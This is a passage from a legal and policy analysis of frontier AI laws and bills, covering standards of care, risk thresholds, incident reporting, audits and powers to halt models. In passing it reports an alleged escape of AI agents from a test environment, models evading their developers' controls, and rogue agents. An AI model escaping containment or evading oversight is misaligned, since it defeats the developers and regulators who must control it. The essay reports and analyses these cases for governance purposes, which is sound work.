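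A narrower duty, to assess risks and inform the public, would be easier to defend. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life because it had not properly assessed the risks of a gold mine that used cyanide or informed the public about them. By analogy, a European government might have to investigate the dangers of frontier models and publish its findings, even if nobody could yet show that a catastrophe was probable.

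## What standard of care applies

Every powerful model carries some chance of disaster, so a law on catastrophic risk also has to specify how much of that risk a developer may take. The frontier AI texts contain five standards of care, and two of them let the developer set its own acceptable level of risk.

| Standard | Text | Who sets the level | Who checks | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
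| Reasonable care against unreasonable risk | SB 1047 | Courts, case by case | Attorney general, outside auditors | Developers learn the level late |
| No deployment at unreasonable risk | RAISE Act as first passed | Courts, case by case | Attorney general | "Unreasonable" has no fixed meaning |
| Compliance with the developer's own framework | SB 53, RAISE Act as amended | The developer | Attorney general | Modest promises are the safest |
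| Acceptance criteria that the developer justifies | EU Code of Practice | The developer | AI Office | No outside measure of "acceptable" |
| Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | FRONTIER Act bill | Congress sets the formula, licensed verifiers propose the tests | Verifiers, Commerce Department | Depends on probabilities nobody can measure |

### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care to keep its model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Until August 2024 the bill had required "reasonable assurance", which sounds closer to a guarantee, but Wiener softened the standard after AI companies objected. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which courts have long applied to drivers, doctors and factories. Under the bill, courts were to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully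 the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

Under that comparison, a court could still have found the industry's usual practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio receiver would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working receivers at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later expressed the test for negligence as a formula, under which a precaution is required if its burden is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm.

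Developers may find it hard to know in advance how much care the law requires. A surgeon accused of carelessness can point to textbooks and a century of verdicts, but a developer in 2024 had almost no case law and little expert agreement on how to make a frontier model safe. A jury would also judge the developer's precautions after the harm, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before.

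Some legal scholars would rely on a duty of care even without a new statute. Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) argues that negligence is the right approach because it focuses on the people who build and manage a system. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) doubts that negligence would be enough, since a victim would struggle to prove which precaution the developer should have taken. Weil proposes strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, and punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. If a model's escape caused $10 million in damage but could easily have killed thousands, the court would also make the developer pay for the risk of those deaths.

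Tort law is limited because no company could pay for a million deaths and nobody could sue over extinction. Weil's proposal addresses this limit, but a court would need to estimate a disaster that didn't happen, with as little evidence as the developer had.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, went further than a duty of care by prohibiting a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that had taken every sensible precaution would still have had to hold the model back if the remaining risk was unreasonable. SB 1047 had a similar ban alongside its duty of care. The March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act replaced its ban with California's duty to publish and follow a framework.

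Neither bill defined "unreasonable", and American law has used "unreasonable risk" in incompatible ways. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let regulators restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk" of injury. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of a ban on asbestos, largely because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly weighed the ban's costs. In 2016 Congress amended the act to bar the agency from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. A New York court could have followed either approach, but only the one that weighs costs would have let a very useful model lawfully pose a larger risk than a model of little use.

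### The Seoul commitments and "intolerable" risk

The standards that developers set for themselves draw heavily on the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The central promise, quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), is to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

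British safety regulators divide risks into intolerable ones, which nobody may run whatever the benefits, those that an operator may run after reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to need no further work. On that usage, a company that called a risk intolerable could not justify running it even if the benefits included a cure for cancer. The Seoul text, however, lets each company decide what is intolerable, with input from governments as appropriate. It also lets a company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies can keep the same promise in ways that nobody can compare.

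*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of twelve published safety policies by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, so some companies had a policy but did not state when they would stop.

### The developer's own framework

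SB 53 turned this practice into a legal standard by making a large developer's published framework enforceable. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalizes a developer for departing from its own framework, not for falling below a common standard.

Holding each developer to its own commitments rewards modest promises. Suppose one developer commits to delay any model that gives beginners a 10-point uplift in a laboratory study, then releases a model with a 12-point uplift. A second developer sets its threshold at 40 points and releases a model with a 35-point uplift. Only the first developer has broken the law, although the second model is more dangerous. The first developer therefore has an incentive to write a vaguer framework next year.

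Publishing frameworks provides some protection, because journalists, customers and rival companies can see that 40 points is an outlier. It also gives legislators evidence about what developers think they can achieve. Those are good reasons to require frameworks, but they don't make the threshold a developer chooses a measure of care.

### What happens when a self-set standard changes

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' capabilities to safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), version 3.0 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

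An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had said that a model able to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks "could pose serious risks" but that the right threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped this category of risk without setting a threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues. Six weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, completed it in two of ten. OpenAI classed its model as "High" in cyber capability under its own policy and added safeguards. Mythos Preview activated no protocol in Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still restrict access to the model, but no cyber rule in its policy required it to.

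Wording that survives a rewrite can still lose force through interpretation. Anthropic's policy has an upper threshold for models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make novel chemical or biological weapons. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company acknowledged that this wording, taken at face value, would cover that model and "many models already". It called this a very literal reading, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. The same company wrote the threshold, tested the model and then decided that the words meant something narrower, though it may well be right that its drafting was poor.

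Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that safety is a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers. A careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. This argument is serious, but it also counts against relying on standards that developers set for themselves, because every developer can make it about the others.

SB 53 would allow this kind of change. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no approval. The U.S. House bill has a similar rule for large developers. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so the February rewrite did not by itself alter what California could enforce. Anthropic could change that framework in the same way, as long as it did so before violating the old version.

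### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice also lets companies that sign it choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must explain and justify those criteria. They must apply them to each systemic risk and to the model's overall risk, and may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if all of these risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, for example by restricting access or withdrawing the model.

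The criteria take the form of risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger, each with the safeguards a company would need on reaching it. A company might define three tiers for cyberattacks:

1. The model helps a user adapt existing malware.
2. The model finds new software flaws when an expert guides it.
3. The model breaks into a well-defended test network by itself in at least 20 percent of attempts.

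Suppose a new model succeeds in 14 percent of attempts. The Code requires a safety margin, so the company can't conclude from this alone that the model is in the second tier. Samwald and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty that the margin must reflect: the danger may grow after the assessment, the tests may have understated it, and the safeguards may fail. If the company's records show that its testers later got earlier models to score up to eight percentage points higher, it should treat 14 percent as 22 and apply the third tier's safeguards.

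Before release, the company sends the AI Office its justification for releasing the model, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Officials can then check whether any of those conditions have occurred. For example, if the company had relied on a filter that blocks hacking requests, and someone published a reliable way around it, the justification would no longer hold under the company's own conditions.

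The Code doesn't define "acceptable". It allows a company to start the third tier at 60 percent and to express its estimate of the risk in words such as "moderate". The main outside constraint is that the framework must be state of the art, so a company whose tiers were much laxer than its rivals' would have trouble showing that it met this requirement. If every company set the line at 60 percent, the requirement would have little effect, and a European official would have to argue, as Learned Hand did about radios, that a whole industry can fall short of the required care.

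### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act bill would require a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the only one of the five standards that explicitly considers benefits. Congress would set the standard, and each licensed verifier would propose benchmarks for applying it, in a plan that the Commerce Department must approve. Two verifiers could use different benchmarks, and the developer would choose which verifier to hire.

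The standard applies only to very large developers, and the July text does not directly require them to meet it. They must hire a verifier, respond to its recommendations and report what they have done or intend to do. They can be penalized for failing to do these things, but not for failing to reach the acceptable level. The department's regulations might fill this gap, since they must specify when corrective action is mandatory.

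To illustrate the balance with hypothetical figures, suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and a verifier values each life at $13 million, slightly below the Department of Transportation's figure. The verifier considers two disasters, one that would kill one million people and one that would kill all eight billion.

| Deaths if it happens | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected loss per year | Do $20 billion in benefits outweigh it? |
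| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $130 million | Yes |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $1.04 trillion | No |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $104 billion | No |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10 million | 800 | $10.4 billion | Yes |

The model passes easily if the worst scenario is a million deaths, but fails by a factor of 50 if extinction is included at the same probability. A developer would therefore remove $1 trillion from the calculation if it successfully denied that extinction was a "foreseeable and material" risk.

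Once extinction is included, the result depends on whether its yearly chance is above about one in 5.2 million. Nobody can measure that chance, and experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than a factor of ten.

Developers can adjust the benefits just as easily, because the bill counts anticipated benefits. A developer could claim a 1 percent chance that its model will lead to a treatment that saves 10 million lives within the year. At $13 million a life, the expected benefit is $1.3 trillion, enough to outweigh even the second row of the table.

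The value placed on a life is also doubtful at this scale. Economists derive it from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Multiplying it by eight billion people gives $104 quadrillion, roughly 900 times annual world output. A verifier could reasonably refuse to put a price on extinction, but the bill provides no other way to compare it with benefits.

Even when the probabilities are known, the balance can excuse a developer from cheap precautions. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster that would kill one million people, which has an expected loss of $130 million a year. The safeguard would prevent $65 million in expected losses, so Learned Hand's formula for reasonable care requires it. The FRONTIER balance doesn't, because $20 billion already outweighs $130 million. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to pass the overall balance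 and also take every precaution worth its cost.

The bill also weighs every kind of benefit against only one kind of harm, catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. Under this standard, a model that enabled $15 billion a year in small frauds would look no worse than one that enabled none. The argument for counting benefits is that some powerful models may prevent deaths, and a standard that ignored this could keep a valuable medical tool off the market. The EU Code doesn't require a company to consider benefits when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and a company could fairly complain that this leaves out half of the decision.

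### How other industries set limits

Regulators in other industries often set a numerical limit on risk instead of balancing it against benefits each time. Koessler and colleagues collected examples from several of them.

| Industry | Harm | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
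| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

When a risk falls between their two limits, British regulators require operators to reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than their benefits are worth. This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula. Under his formula, an operator would not have to install a $100 million safeguard that prevented $65 million in expected losses, but British regulators would probably require it.

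These standards lead to a very different assessment of the disaster with one million deaths than the FRONTIER balance does. Its yearly chance of one in 100,000 is ten times the most lenient limit that Koessler and colleagues report for accidents with 1,000 deaths, and the disaster would kill a thousand times as many people.

The existing limits don't settle what the limit for AI should be. The Swiss and British figures for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from another industry or country, and few worked them out from costs and benefits. The maritime industry tried to do so by taking aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying it to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made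 it.

A regulator must also decide which dangers share a limit. American authorities used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch, but later replaced them with one limit on the total risk, set at about the sum of the three. Separate limits don't show the total risk. An AI developer that accepted a one in 100,000 chance each of biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would accept about a three in 100,000 chance overall.

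### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. A regulator or developer would set one, model how harm could occur, and work out which capability would push the risk over the limit. The developer would then test its AI models mainly for that capability, because capability tests are much more reliable than risk estimates.

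Suppose the limit is that a model may add at most a one in 100,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If specialists expect five serious attempts a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in 500,000. The developer would then look for the laboratory performance that corresponds to that increase and set its capability threshold there. If there are actually 50 attempts a year, the permitted increase is only one in five million, and the threshold is far too lenient. Intelligence agencies may have better information about the number of attempts, but developers usually don't.

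The argument for setting a limit despite such weak numbers is that developers already accept some risk whenever they release a model, without stating how much. Choosing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit also lets the company compare dangers. Without one, it might unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens.

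A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an estimate between assessors, so that one judges how likely an attacker is to obtain a pathogen, another judges how likely the attacker is to grow it, and neither sees how their answer affects the result. They conclude that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They also think regulators should eventually set the thresholds, because society bears the risk.

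Comparing a model with its rivals can also shrink an estimate of added risk, just as it shrinks the measured uplift in a laboratory study. The problem gets worse if a company also counts models it expects its rivals to release, because each company can then justify its own recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

### A common floor for developers

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common minimum levels that outsiders could check, while leaving each company free to set stricter ones. They examined cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and got a usable result for two of the three.

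One estimate of the harm from cyberattacks multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. It then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI and adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model. Assuming that global cybercrime causes an estimated $500 billion in damage a year, open access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the addition below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release would give them.

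These figures are weak. The starting estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves, as they acknowledge. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, so the comparison with $1 billion is barely relevant to SB 53, which requires that much damage from a single incident.

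The lowest risk level the study proposes doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would reach it by completing the whole simulated network attack at least once, within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of trials. No model had done so before 2026, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did in April, so this level was already too late to serve as a warning when the study appeared. The study also proposes higher levels for models that discover flaws on their own and models that break into hardened targets.

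The statistical rule for the floor is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, but it doesn't. The study requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, and with the method it specifies, a single success is always enough. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of reaching the floor in ten trials and a 63 percent chance in a hundred. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 5 percent would solve this, but someone would have to justify that threshold.

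For biological weapons, the study found no test that covers the whole path from planning to release, can still distinguish better models, and has been checked by independent groups. It divides an attack into stages and multiplies their chances of success. A model that raises the chance of good planning from 50 to 100 percent only doubles the overall chance, while one that raises the chance of turning a pathogen into a usable weapon from 1 to 10 percent increases it tenfold. Existing tests mostly measure planning and laboratory knowledge, where models already do well, and nobody has reliable estimates for the later stages. The study specifies what a floor should eventually measure but doesn't set one. It also focuses on mass-casualty attacks, so a model could stay below a future floor and still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which starts at 51 casualties.

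Under the proposal, a model reaches the floor for automated AI research if AI progress runs at no less than five times its earlier rate for at least three months. This threshold comes from OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, judged over a year. The study shows that the two can match, since twice the normal rate for 12 months and five times the normal rate for three months both give an extra 12 months' worth of progress.

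They tested the rule on Mythos Preview, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 a year before. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the floor. It is above the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, but it was measured over less than half a year, and that threshold also requires that the automation of research plausibly explain much of the increase. A floor that every company can accept will tend to follow the most permissive company's wording, as this one does.

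Outsiders could already check the cyber floor by running the same simulated attack, but no existing law lets them enforce it. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU Code or a successor to SB 53 might eventually do so. For now, a Californian developer whose model completes the attack ten times out of ten has no duty to respond unless its own framework requires it.

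## What duties and powers the definition triggers

Most duties in frontier AI laws require a developer to write a document and then publish it or send it to an official, and few provisions let anyone stop a model. The table lists the duties and powers that accompany the defined term, which is "catastrophic risk" in the American texts and "systemic risk" in the EU's. Its last column applies the deletion test, showing what would remain if legislators deleted the term and every phrase that depends on it.

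| Duty or power | State laws | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act bill | What remains without the term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Large developers publish one | Signatories send one to the AI Office | Large developers publish one | Nothing |
| Report on each new model | Public report; large developers add risk assessments | Report to the AI Office before release | Public report with any risk assessments | In the US, basic facts such as the release date |
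| Report on internal use | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule (California, New York) | No separate report | Every three months, unless the Commerce Department agrees to another schedule | Nothing |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In the US, weight thefts and losses of control |
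| Whistleblower protection | California | General EU whistleblower law | None | Protection for reporting breaches of the law |
| Outside checks | Illinois | External evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Yearly audit; continuing verification for very large developers | Nothing |
| Registration | New York | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | Large developers, every year | The American registers |
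| Power to stop a model | None | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commerce Department can issue emergency orders | The EU power |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | The fines, with less to enforce |

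Without the term "catastrophic risk", SB 53 would lose most of its substance, because a developer would have nothing to put in its framework. The developer would still have to publish a new model's intended uses and the languages it supports, and report a loss of control that injured someone. The EU would lose even more without the term "systemic risk", because the AI Act has a separate tier of duties only for models with that risk. Providers would still have the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy.

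### When a deadline starts to run

SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer that investigated for a month could argue that it discovered the incident only at the end. The U.S. House of Representatives bill prevents that argument by starting its 72-hour reporting period when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

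Neither deadline starts if nobody notices the incident. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits suing five developers allege that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped a test environment in July. Frameworks under SB 53 and the federal bill must cover how a developer identifies incidents, but the developer decides how closely to watch its models. OpenAI has itself asked California to fill this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. (The article adds that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047.)

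SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation for disclosing a violation of the act or a serious danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An engineer who warned that a model might kill ten people, too few to meet the definition, would have to show a violation or rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 limits relief to injunctions and attorneys' fees, so a court couldn't award her damages under the act, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The federal bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee who did so.

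### Audits and independent verification

The federal bill's yearly audit would check only whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization, which would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough.

The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to reply with the corrective action it had taken or planned, and the verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on that reply. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy and send the Commerce Department the verifier's opinion. If new information undermined a favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to submit a supplemental report.

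Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that overrated mortgage securities before 2008. The bill counters this conflict of interest mainly through licensing. The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

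### Whether the fines are large enough

SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the act without risking a fine under it. The fines are also small for the companies they cover. The maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion a year. The European Commission, which has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, could fine the same developer up to $1.2 billion.

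The federal bill counts each day as a separate violation, so the maximum fine for leaving a framework unpublished for a year would be $365 million. The list of finable violations in the section on verification probably contains one wrong cross-reference. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, even though a developer can't violate that subsection, and omits the next one, on keeping records.

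### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier model, including one that a developer uses only internally. An order would go through up to four stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.
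2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of that request and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in effect.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, each time with a new finding.

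The Secretary could lose the power to issue a final order by taking too long to decide. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary took until day 50 to decide, the provisional order would already have lapsed, and it would be too late for a final one. The bill also prohibits a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, so the model could go back into use because of a missed deadline, even if it was as dangerous as before.

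The developer would have little protection during the first 45 days, because courts couldn't review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The threat of prison may matter more than the fine, which would be at most $10 million a day, because a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day.

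Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The request must be "necessary and appropriate", but the Article doesn't require a casualty figure or an imminent catastrophe. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a model. Governor Newsom has since ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

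### What "imminent" leaves open

The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is much broader than it sounds, because the adjectives describe the risk and not the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of harm, so a model that creates such a chance today poses a present risk, even if nobody is likely to die for five years. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend any model that poses a catastrophic risk. "Impending" extends the power to a model in training that will soon pose one.

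A court might instead require the harm itself to be near, because that is what people ordinarily mean by an imminent risk. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox. The Supreme Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad statutory definition. A developer would cite that case against a Secretary who stopped a model over a distant danger.

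The narrower reading could make the power unusable while an order could still prevent the harm. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and specialists expect an attacker to need eight months. An order would have to come before publication, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but the deaths would still be months away.

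The definition of imminent danger in American workplace safety law would handle this better. It covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove them. Publishing the weights would meet that test, while a danger that an audit could correct next year would not. Congress could adopt the same idea without changing the casualty figure.

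The definition also doesn't specify how probable the harm must be or how good the evidence must be. The Secretary must apply any published assessment methods before making a finding, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any. The Secretary doesn't have to consider a model's benefits either, so a model could pass the bill's main standard of care because its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and still be suspended.

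The bill also makes this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The more risks "imminent" covers, the more federal actions under other laws the bill would block. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off access to two of its models for 19 days because of federal export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under the bill, the lawfulness of a similar restriction would depend on whether officials had acted in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk or for another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country.

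### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

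Anthropic's draft uses California's figures but lists fewer causes. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If a model gave a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent, the Commerce Department could seek to suspend the model under the FRONTIER Act but apparently not under Anthropic's draft.

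The main difference is who decides to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would do so and the developer would challenge the order afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer and report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The evaluators wouldn't need a license, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

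Anthropic's approach has some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Bullock, for instance, thinks it has better rules on auditors' access to information. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft would cover developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell, which would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

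### Whether the threshold is too high for a halt

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. Developers of such a model would still have duties to test, publish and report, so the article goes too far in concluding that the government couldn't regulate it at all. But the article is right that the government couldn't block the model, even though regulators order recalls of cars and medicines over far fewer than 50 deaths.

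The same figure is also used differently in frameworks and in emergencies. In a framework, a developer uses it to decide which dangers to study, and wrongly including one wastes some staff time. In an emergency, someone has to show quickly, with incomplete evidence, that a particular model poses a risk above the figure. An official might have good evidence that an agent is breaking into company networks but none about whether the damage will reach $1 billion. She wouldn't have to wait for the damage, because the figure applies to the risk, but she would have to defend a forecast of it.

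Anthropic's draft adds further conditions, which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called an "absurdly high bar" in comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. By Calvin's account, the department would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to the department's view. The court would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer. Calvin thinks a halt would be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

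States can also seek court orders against AI developers under existing law. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas, one of eight states that sued OpenAI in autumn 2026, asked a court to halt testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. Its suit relies on state consumer protection law, which has no 50-casualty threshold. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws. Calvin reads Anthropic's draft as barring states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

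The case for a narrow power is that officials might abuse a broad one. Bullock called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He added that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily misuse emergency powers. Anthropic has reason to worry, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. A wrongful halt would also be expensive. A company that earned $40 billion a year from one model would lose about $4.9 billion in sales over the 45 days of a provisional order.

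Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill by comparing it to emergency rules for workplaces and chemicals, which let a court act quickly. He agreed that the standard can't be so high that the power never gets used. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, replies that those rules cover ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards.

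That reply is persuasive about the order of events, but it doesn't justify 45 days without a judge. Under the workplace safety law that Cimino cites, a court can issue a restraining order without notice, but only for up to five days. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately and require a judge to review the order within five days. It could also set a lower casualty threshold for partial restrictions, such as barring certain uses or groups of users, which the FRONTIER Act already allows, because they cost the developer and its customers less than a complete shutdown.

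### California's threshold as a national standard

Cimino confirmed that Anthropic took its threshold directly from California law. Critics think that law is too weak to be a federal standard. thezvi argues that the thresholds were always a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher, and that the incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for lower ones. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, complained that Anthropic's draft is weaker in places than existing state law, including in its reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covers.

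The objection is strongest when a federal law overrides the states. SB 53 requires no outside audits and gives regulators no power to stop a model, but other states can go further, as Illinois did with third-party evaluation. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from adding to it, no state could require more than California did in its first attempt. Anthropic accepted much of this reasoning in its June framework, where it opposed overriding state law unless the federal law met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures.

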